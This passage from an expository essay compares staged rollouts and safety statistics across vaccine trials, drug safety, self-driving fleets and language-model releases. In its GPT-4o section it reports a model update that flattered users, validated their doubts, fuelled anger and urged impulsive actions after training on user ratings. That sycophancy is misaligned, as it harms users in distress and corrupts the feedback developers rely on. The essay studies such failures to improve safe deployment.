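The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, had to show that their vaccines did not cause the same injury. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck designed the RotaTeq trial around intussusception. Infants received the first dose at six to 12 weeks of age, partly because the condition is less common then and extra cases would stand out. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed this follow-up for more than 99.9 percent of infants. A committee that did not know which infants had received the vaccine decided whether each suspected case was real. After each confirmed case, a separate safety board learned which group the infant was in and reconsidered whether the trial should continue.

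The board had two stopping boundaries, one for cases within 42 days of a dose and one for vaccinated infants who fell ill within a week. A boundary was crossed when the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the relative risk rose above 1. Six cases within 42 days in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group would cross a boundary, as would three vaccinated cases within a week of a dose, even with one placebo case within 42 days. Merck's statisticians made no correction for repeated looks at the data because they preferred a false alarm to a missed harm. Since cases were so rare, the chance of stopping the trial of a harmless vaccine was still only 6 percent. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk crossed a boundary 85 or 91 percent of the time, depending on which study of RotaShield supplied the pattern.

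At the end of the trial, the upper limit for the vaccine's relative risk also had to be 10 or less. The trial would recruit 60,000 infants, then add 10,000 at a time until it met this condition or reached 100,000. The first 60,000 did not meet the condition, so the trial added another group. A trial with a fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants.

*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports that intussusception occurred within 42 days of a dose in six of 34,035 vaccinated infants and five of 34,003 on placebo. The estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Over a full year, there were 12 cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group.

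This interval alone could not rule out a risk as high as RotaShield's. About 1.4 infants in 10,000 would develop intussusception during the observation periods without a vaccine, so an excess of 1 in 10,000 would give a relative risk of about 1.7, well within the interval. The better evidence is that the trial never crossed a boundary, as it probably would have with a vaccine as dangerous as RotaShield. The first-week boundary was especially useful because it focused on the days when RotaShield caused most of its harm.

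The Rotarix trial gave the vaccine to 31,673 infants and a placebo to 31,552, in Latin America and Finland. Six vaccinated infants and seven on placebo had intussusception within 31 days of a dose. The vaccinated group's risk could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.9 fewer cases per 10,000 infants to 2.2 more, compared with placebo. According to the FDA's *statistical review and evaluation rotarix*, the trial's safety condition required the upper end of that range to be below six more cases per 10,000.

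### What surveillance found afterwards

Both newer vaccines turned out to carry a small risk of intussusception. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* estimates about one to six additional cases per 100,000 infants in several high- and middle-income countries, and notes that the trials could not have detected an increase below one per 10,000. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) examined 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq and found about 1.5 additional cases per 100,000. A randomised trial would need more than a million infants in each group to have a good chance of detecting an increase that small.

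| Vaccine | Cases in trials, vaccine group | Cases in trials, placebo group | Excess found after licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | 5 of 10,054 (including related vaccines) | 1 of 4,633 | 9 to 20 per 100,000 infants |
| RotaTeq | 6 of 34,035 | 5 of 34,003 | About 1.5 per 100,000 first doses |
| Rotarix | 6 of 31,673 | 7 of 31,552 | About 5 per 100,000 infants |

The Rotarix figure comes from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network that the CDC set up with US health plans in 1990. It links vaccination records to later diagnoses, and grew to cover more than nine million people at any one time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes its weekly monitoring, which began in 2005. The health plans send a few counts, such as the number of people vaccinated and the number with a particular diagnosis, and the network checks them with MaxSPRT, the sequential test that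 does not require a guess about the size of the harm. The network first used Wald's test, which does require one. In one case, that test signalled that a new vaccine doubled a risk, while a version set to look for a 20 percent increase indicated no increase.

*Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* (2014) reports six cases within a week of 207,955 Rotarix doses, compared with 0.72 expected from past rates. The data took five years to accumulate because most infants in the network received RotaTeq instead. With the MaxSPRT threshold from the earlier example, three cases within the first 117,000 doses would have been enough to raise an alarm.

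Such surveillance can detect larger risks much faster. Suppose the network had monitored RotaShield this way, and the vaccine caused one additional case per 10,000 infants in the week after the first dose. With the same threshold, the network would have had about an 85 percent chance of raising the alarm within 41,000 first doses, less than a tenth of the number of infants who received the vaccine. This calculation assumes that every case is reported to the network immediately. Davis says the network's early system identified the RotaShield risk relatively easily in a replay of historical data.

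The network also found that toddlers who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had about twice as many seizures, nearly all caused by fever, as those who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. The combined vaccine reached the market in 2005, and in February 2008 the CDC's advisory committee stopped preferring it over separate injections. The CDC later recommended separate injections for most children's first dose.

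Comparing current rates of harm with past rates can also mislead. When the network tested its methods on a newer whooping cough vaccine, it appeared to cause more seizures than the older one, although trials had suggested the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures in the meantime. Once the statisticians adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk. The method is still used, including for a vaccine given in pregnancy against the respiratory virus RSV. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following an alarm with a large study that can better account for differences between the people compared.

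A gradual release can also supply the evidence that a trial lacks. India licensed a rotavirus vaccine called ROTAVAC in 2014 after a trial of about 7,000 infants, too few to assess the risk of intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* used the vaccine's introduction in three states to measure that risk and found no increase within 21 days of a dose.

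Health authorities kept recommending the newer vaccines because they could compare the harm with a measured benefit. *Quantitative Benefit-Risk Models Used for Rotavirus Vaccination* cites an estimate that RotaTeq prevents 53,444 hospital stays among young US children for every 45 it causes.

### Harms that fell mainly on women

A drug can pass its trials and still pose greater risks to women than to men. In January 2001, the US General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, found that eight of ten prescription drugs withdrawn since 1997 had posed greater health risks to women. Four of the eight may have harmed more women because doctors prescribed them mainly to women. The other four were widely used by both sexes, and three of those could cause a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance to which women are more prone.

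Only the last four drugs clearly suggest that women had a higher harm rate, since greater use alone can explain a larger number of injuries. Ten drugs are also a small sample. If each drug were equally likely to be more dangerous for either sex, at least eight of ten would be more dangerous for women about 5 percent of the time. But a standard-sized trial programme could easily miss a difference in harm rates between the sexes. If half of the 100 patients treated for a year are women and none of those 50 women is harmed, the rate among women could still be as high as 6 percent.

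Addressing a drug's harm can take a long time even when there are enough patients to detect it, as happened with the sleeping pill zolpidem. The FDA approved it in 1992, and in January 2013 halved the recommended starting dose for women from 10 to 5 milligrams because women clear the drug from their bodies more slowly than men. In trials with about 250 men and 250 women, around 15 percent of the women and 3 percent of the men still had enough zolpidem in their blood to impair their driving eight hours after a 10-milligram dose.

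Detecting a difference that large with 80 percent power in a one-sided 5 percent test takes only about 70 people of each sex. A trial that counted car crashes would have needed far more, because crashes are rare. Higher blood levels do not prove that women crashed more often, but researchers could measure this warning sign in a small trial without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

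The RotaTeq trial could be so precise because researchers already knew from an earlier vaccine which injury to look for and when it would appear. The developer of a general-purpose AI system can do something similar for a specific harm, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. The developer can define the harm in advance and have reviewers judge suspected cases without knowing which version the user had. But a stopping boundary for that harm does not protect people from the many other harms the system could cause.

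Vaccine trials also test a fixed product. RotaTeq's manufacturer used the final formulation throughout its four-year trial, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months. If a harm takes up to 42 days to appear and a developer replaces its model after 60 days, only people who began using it in the first 18 days can be followed for the full 42 days on the same version. Combining results from successive versions gives a larger sample, but the average may hide a fault in the latest version.

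Parents in the RotaTeq trial had agreed to take part, and regular contact with them meant that few cases of bowel obstruction could go unnoticed. AI developers usually have neither this kind of consent nor this kind of follow-up. Also, one infant's bowel obstruction does not make another's more likely, but criminals can learn from one another how to misuse an AI system, so the harm rate may rise during a rollout even if the model stays the same.

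In other respects, AI developers have an easier task. Merck needed more than 500 trial sites to follow about 68,000 infants, whereas a popular chatbot can reach that many users within minutes. Its developer can assign users to versions at random and keep a complete record of their conversations. The developer can also withdraw a faulty version from everyone at once, which is impossible with vaccine doses already given.

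The speed helps only if evidence of harm also arrives quickly. A developer that gives a new model to 1 percent of 100 million users at once has exposed a million people before the first complaint, much as the doctors running the TGN1412 trial in London had treated nearly all their volunteers before the first headache. Waiting two weeks before the next stage, as those doctors planned to do, would not help anyone already exposed in the first stage.

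## What self-driving fleets show about growing in steps

Merck followed 68,000 infants before doctors used RotaTeq widely. A self-driving car company can't do the same, because only a fleet already in wide use could drive enough miles to reveal the rarest harms. Companies therefore start with a few cars and add more as long as the safety record stays good. In this section, an exposure is usually a mile of driving.

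### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would cover 22 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to drive that far.

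| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no cases | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

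Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rates as exactly known. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the death rate has fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

Derek Jones objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that nothing limits a developer to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, instead of the 400 years that 100 cars would need. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use in advance, not how to judge cars already in mass use. If those 100,000 cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers and nobody stopped them, about 30 people would die in the first 275 million miles.

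### Adding what the developer already knows

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. A developer also has evidence from simulations, closed-track tests and software checks. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the driving record. It starts from a prior, which states how plausible each possible harm rate is before the driving data, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But few people can justify a complete prior, and the result depends heavily on the prior when there are no accidents.

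*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the harm rate is below some target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least reassuring answer.

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The least reassuring prior puts the other 10 percent just above the human death rate, because a car with that rate is too dangerous but takes the longest to reveal itself. If p is the human death rate per mile, then after n miles without a death the assessor's confidence that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers is approximately

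0.9 / [0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−pn)]

This reaches 95 percent confidence after about 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million needed from the miles alone. The 100-car fleet would still need more than three years to drive that far, and anyone who doubts the initial 90 percent has reason to doubt the result.

### Confidence bootstrapping

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a weaker requirement. Assessors have to show only that the fleet will probably get through its next limited period without a mishap, rather than that it will be safe for its whole life. A mishap can be any event the assessor wants to predict, such as a serious accident caused by the driving system. Each safe period then justifies a longer one, a process the paper calls "confidence bootstrapping".

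In the simplest version, the assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have a fault, every mile carries the same unknown harm rate q. After a past distance A without a mishap, the probability of covering a further distance B without one is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(A + B)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^A]

A conservative estimate uses the value of q that makes this probability lowest. That value is intermediate, because a fault with a high q would probably have caused a mishap already, and one with a very low q probably won't cause one in the next period either.

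For example, suppose that P is 92 percent and the fleet has driven a million miles without a mishap. For the next five million miles, the worst case is a fault that causes a mishap every 2.7 million miles on average. A fleet with that fault would have had a 69 percent chance of driving the first million miles without a mishap, so the clean record lowers the probability of a fault only from 8 to 5.7 percent. If the fault exists, it has an 84 percent chance of causing a mishap in the next five million miles. The overall risk is 84 percent of 5.7 percent, or 4.8 percent, so the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the next five million miles will also be free of mishaps.

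Bishop and colleagues call this distance the confidence horizon. It grows in proportion to the safe miles already driven, but a growing fleet covers it sooner. With a fleet of constant size, one safe year in this example supports confidence in the next five. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the mileage then takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so the first year supports confidence in only the next 1.45 years.

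| Confidence horizon, as a multiple of miles already driven | Initial confidence needed (P) for 95% confidence | Horizon after one year of steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 82% | 5 months |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 years |
| 10 | 93% | 2.3 years |
| 100 | 95% | 9 years |

One of their examples is a vehicle for restricted sites such as mines. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, a total of 120 vehicle-months, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. The five vehicles alone would take ten years to accumulate that many. But if production then begins at ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to ten months. If the factory makes only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. An operator can therefore decide how much warning time it wants and set the pace of growth to match. The method resembles a risk budget, except that it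 limits the probability of any mishap instead of the total loss.

For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues assume a belief that the harm rate is very low, since they do not expect anyone to believe it is zero. This gives almost the same answer while the fleet is small. In their example, a developer is 80 percent confident that its car will have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 percent confidence in each step. Each step can then include up to three times as much driving as the fleet has already done. One car can drive for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. After those 13 vehicle-months, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

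### The same idea in aviation

An earlier version of this argument concerned airliners. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights. Flight tests before approval might provide about 1,000. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that regulators at first need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service. If those months pass safely, the flights completed by then can support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

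Rushby and his colleagues think this explains how aircraft software approval really works, although regulators do not describe it in these terms. They propose ways to test the theory but report no results. One test is to ask regulators how many of 100 approved software systems they would expect to ever fail because of a particular kind of fault. The answers would give a rough value for P.

Airliners have a very good safety record overall, but that record is only limited evidence that a new type of aircraft is safe. Strigini notes that the hard question at approval is whether the new type is one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

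### Koopman's objection

The safety engineer Philip Koopman argued in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), that expanding a fleet because its own record so far is clean exposes other road users to undue risk. He also argued that starting from a belief that the system is "probably perfect" does not solve this problem, and that phased software updates have the same weakness.

The arithmetic supports part of this objection. In the example with a million safe miles, most of the assessor's confidence came from the starting figure of 92 percent. If 50 percent were a fairer starting figure, the risk of a mishap in the next five million miles could be as high as 35 percent instead of 5 percent. A developer that wants to expand has a reason to prefer the higher starting figure. In the test-fleet example, the 10 percent risks at each step add up to at most about 20 percent, the initial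 probability that the car is less safe than the developer believes. But pedestrians and other drivers share that risk without having agreed to it.

Koopman proposes basing each expansion on the safety case (the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe) rather than on miles driven. A near miss that contradicts an assumption in the safety case could then halt the expansion before anyone is hurt. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) similarly calls for a deployment decision that combines testing with rigorous engineering, feedback from operation and an open safety culture.

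The strongest argument against delay is that it also leads to deaths if self-driving cars will eventually be safer than human drivers. Strigini mentions another RAND report that favoured rapid adoption for this reason, despite the difficulty of proving safety first. Rapid adoption would shift risk from future road users to present ones, and statistics alone cannot justify that.

Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps as often as weekly, may invalidate past experience, and so may every change in the cars' surroundings. A developer that discarded its earlier driving record after each update would never have enough miles to judge its rate of deaths, however large its fleet.

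Bishop and colleagues accept much of this. Their formula assumes that the harm rate stays constant and that future trips resemble past ones, so a summer record is weak evidence of safety in winter. They consider the method suitable for the whole life of simple vehicles in controlled places, but only for the early period of cars on public roads. After an update, the old record still counts if the developer can show convincingly that the update did not make the car less safe.

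### After an update or a failure

Assessors can rarely be certain that a change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence an old record provides when the assessor is only fairly confident that the change did no harm. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of driving in winter and 9 percent in summer, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous.

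After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident that the car fails in fewer than one situation in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to only 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer situations would, and further winter driving adds less and less. The example keeps the software fixed, and the paper leaves updates to future work. Updates may be harder to handle because weather records can show that summer is easier, whereas new software may fail in situations that the old software handled well.

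In the bootstrapping model, a single failure proves that the system has a fault and removes all the confidence based on P. Bishop and colleagues find this loss of confidence reasonable early on, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and the developer then needs another method.

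The method also needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. As long as there are no failures, a log that omits the type of failure supports the same conclusions as a detailed one. After a single failure, an assessor using the less detailed log can greatly underestimate how many further correct decisions are needed to regain confidence. In an extreme case, an assessor who takes the type into account needs about a thousand times as many to regain 95 percent confidence, and under weaker assumptions no number is enough.

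This is because a good monitor might almost never make that mistake, so even one instance is strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure, and not what kind, misses this evidence. Salako and Muhammad also show that a long clean record can mislead if failures come in clusters, since the cars may have met easy conditions for a long time.

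### What Waymo's record can show

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation required. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published results for 271 million miles without a human driver. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet adds about 50 million miles every quarter, a distance that would take the 100-car test fleet more than two years.

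Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 under Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. With 185 cases, the fleet's true rate is probably within about 15 percent of the observed one, so chance cannot explain the difference.

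The benchmark is a larger source of doubt. It works out to 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the national rate of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles that Kalra and Paddock used. Some of the gap is reasonable, because Waymo drives mainly in cities and many injuries go unreported. But compared with the national rate, Waymo's own rate of about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles would look only slightly better. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for example by comparing driving in easy conditions with an average that includes hard ones.

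Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. An empty car has no occupant to injure, so the same driving will produce fewer injuries per mile than it would in a car with a driver.

Comparisons by outsiders and in scientific journals therefore matter. Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles, and found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, then made its own comparison over about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo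 robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Over that distance, this is about 64 crashes instead of 203. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is probably between 60 and 76 percent.

There is thus enough data to estimate the rates of all crashes and of crashes with injuries, and to estimate the rate of serious crashes less precisely. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's latest figure, but a reduction that large leaves few crashes to count. For example, if human drivers would have had 60 serious crashes and Waymo had three, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

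Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's fatality rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. The 275-million-mile calculation assumes no deaths, regardless of fault, but Waymo's record includes a death from January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. With one death, a fleet needs 435 million miles to show that its rate is no higher than the national one, and with two it needs 578 million.

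These totals also combine many versions of the software. If Waymo updated its cars every week, each version would drive about 3.8 million miles and have two or three injury crashes. An alarm set to go off at six crashes in a week would do so by chance about 5 percent of the time, even if the software were no less safe. If an update doubled the injury rate, the alarm would catch it in the first week only 43 percent of the time. The fleet is large enough to show that Waymo's cars have caused relatively few injuries on average, but not to show within days that the newest version is as safe as the last.

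A good average also doesn't settle how the cars will do in a new city. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the overall result. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the number of crashes tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor, according to Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026).

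### Stopped school buses

A fleet can have few crashes and still handle one situation badly. US drivers must stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, 19 times between the start of the school year and late November 2025, according to the school district. No child was hurt, but several of the cases came after Waymo had changed the software to fix the problem. In December the company issued a recall of about 3,000 cars, which it carried out through a software update.

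Crash statistics would not have revealed this fault, since there were no crashes. The district found it because its buses carry cameras, which recorded an unusually high fraction of the violations. The relevant exposure was the number of encounters with stopped school buses rather than miles driven, and a small fleet has few such encounters. Suppose, hypothetically, that a car encounters a stopped bus once every 5,000 miles and mishandles one encounter in 100. A fleet would then break the law once every 500,000 miles on average. A test fleet that drove 100,000 miles would have an 82 percent chance of committing no violations, while a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would commit about 100 every quarter.

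In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that such unusual situations decide whether self-driving cars are safe, and that recent recalls make it feel as though the industry might be losing. The school-bus example also supports Koopman's preference for relying on a safety case rather than mileage. Stopping for a school bus is a known legal duty, so a developer can test it on a closed road with an empty bus without waiting for the fleet to grow.

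### How little a small fleet can show

Between 2009 and 2015, cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. The true crash rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 15 per million miles. For injury crashes, it could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 5.6 per million miles, or about a quarter to seven times the national injury rate. Kalra and Paddock cite a study that compared the project with human drivers but was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

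Tesla's robotaxi service was at a similar stage in 2025. It began in Austin in June with an employee in each car, and by October Tesla had reported seven crashes to federal regulators and driven about 250,000 miles. That is 28 crashes per million miles, with a 95 percent interval from 11 to 58. This rate isn't directly comparable with the insurance institute's 4.06 for human drivers, because the federal reports include minor contacts that human drivers often leave unreported. The employees may also have prevented some crashes.

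Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, it takes about 96 crashes to estimate a crash rate to within 20 percent. At 28 crashes per million miles, Tesla's fleet would have needed to drive about 3.4 million miles to have that many, nearly 14 times as far as it had driven.

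## Staged releases of language models, case by case

Many of the harms a language model can cause are harder to define than a self-driving car crash, so a developer can run a large, careful test and still measure the wrong thing. In this section, an exposure is a user or a single request, depending on the case.

### GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

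OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. By these measures, people liked the new version. The company's automated evaluations also gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their doubts because the test and evaluation results were favourable.

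More users in the A/B test would not have helped. Suppose people preferred the new version in 52 percent of side-by-side comparisons. The 95 percent interval would run from about 49 to 55 percent after 1,000 comparisons, and from 51.7 to 52.3 percent after 100,000. The larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the flattery. The ratings were an especially poor check because OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the update, which pushed the model towards one of the measures used to judge it. OpenAI now believes that training on this data probably made the model more agreeable.

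The small test may well have contained enough evidence of the fault. If one response in 20 was obviously sycophantic, someone who read 59 responses looking for sycophancy would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. In the Word for Android case, the volunteers' comments were favourable and the experiment revealed the problem. With GPT-4o, the experiment was favourable and the comments revealed the problem, so a developer can't decide in advance to trust numbers over comments.

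By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early usage and feedback. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A slower rollout would have limited the exposure even without a better test. If only 1 percent of users had received the update before Sunday, it would have reached about 5 million weekly users instead of 500 million, which would still have left plenty of people to report the problem.

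OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over doubts like the ones its testers had, even when the A/B results look good. This would give the testers some of the authority of a data monitoring committee.

### Anthropic's routing fault

On 5 August 2025, some requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. The fault affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company began to investigate only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent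 more requests to the wrong servers. The fault peaked on 31 August, when it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

To see why the early share was so hard to detect, suppose users complain about 5 percent of normal answers and 10 percent of misrouted ones. The table gives the number of requests needed in each of two equal groups to detect the increase in complaints with 80 percent power, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

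| Requests compared with normal ones | Complaint rate | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 5.04% | 3.7 million |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 5.8% | 9,900 |
| Misrouted requests only | 10% | 340 |

The fault was 20 times as common in the second row as in the first, which cut the number of requests needed to detect it by a factor of nearly 400. An engineer who knew which requests were affected would have needed only 340 of them, and even at the start, about 42,500 Sonnet 4 requests would have included that many.

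A popular model may receive 3.7 million requests quickly, so the volume of data was probably not the main obstacle. The calculation assumes that affected requests can be compared fairly with unaffected requests from the same days. Anthropic could not make that comparison because nobody suspected the routing. It could compare complaints with those from earlier weeks, but people may have been using the model differently then. In this example, the fault raises complaints 0.8 percent above their usual level in early August and 16 percent above it at the peak, so it would only have passed Microsoft's 10 percent threshold for monitoring without a randomised comparison when it was near its worst.

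The fault looks larger when counted by user instead of by request. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even if only 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 has about a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. A fault in a small share of requests can therefore affect many users, most of whom see one odd answer among dozens of good ones and have little reason to report it.

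Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One corrupted the output of several models, and the other affected a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations also slowed the diagnosis. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

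In March and April 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code worse for different users on different dates. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one bug that made the model forget its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments, one of them only on internal systems, made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. The first ring of users was therefore using a slightly different product from the public. Another change, an instruction to write shorter answers, passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop in quality on one test.

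Detecting a drop from 80 to 77 percent of tasks solved takes about 2,300 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable. If it also withholds each change from a random group of users, it can trace a decline to the change that caused it.

### Users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. The shares in the table come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column is based on about 800 million weekly users that month, a figure from Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

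| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Expected among 10,000 users | Among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 7 | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 15 | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 15 | 1.2 million |

A first stage of 10,000 users would thus include a few people in each category every week, some of them in more than one. The number with signs of psychosis or mania would usually vary between 3 and 12 by chance alone. If a new version doubled the average from 7 to 14, a comparison with 10,000 users of the old version would detect the change only about 45 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would require about 26,500 people in each group, and detecting a 20 percent increase equally often would require about 485,000 in each.

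These shares measure how common the signs are, but don't show that ChatGPT caused them. OpenAI points out that mental illness and distress exist in every society, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in crisis. Some people may also turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. To find out whether a new version makes things worse, OpenAI would have to randomly assign users to the old and new versions. That experiment still wouldn't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot, since both groups would have one.

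The estimates also depend on an automated search that makes mistakes. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If a search found 90 percent of the users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, then among 10,000 users it would flag about six correctly and ten by mistake. A small change in the search could therefore look like a large change in users' mental health.

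A developer can also count the model's bad responses to people in distress. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. This measure is closer to something the company controls, but it doesn't show what happened to the people afterwards. Clinicians who judged the responses agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. If a stage produced 15 conversations about suicidal plans, two clinicians would probably disagree on four of them.

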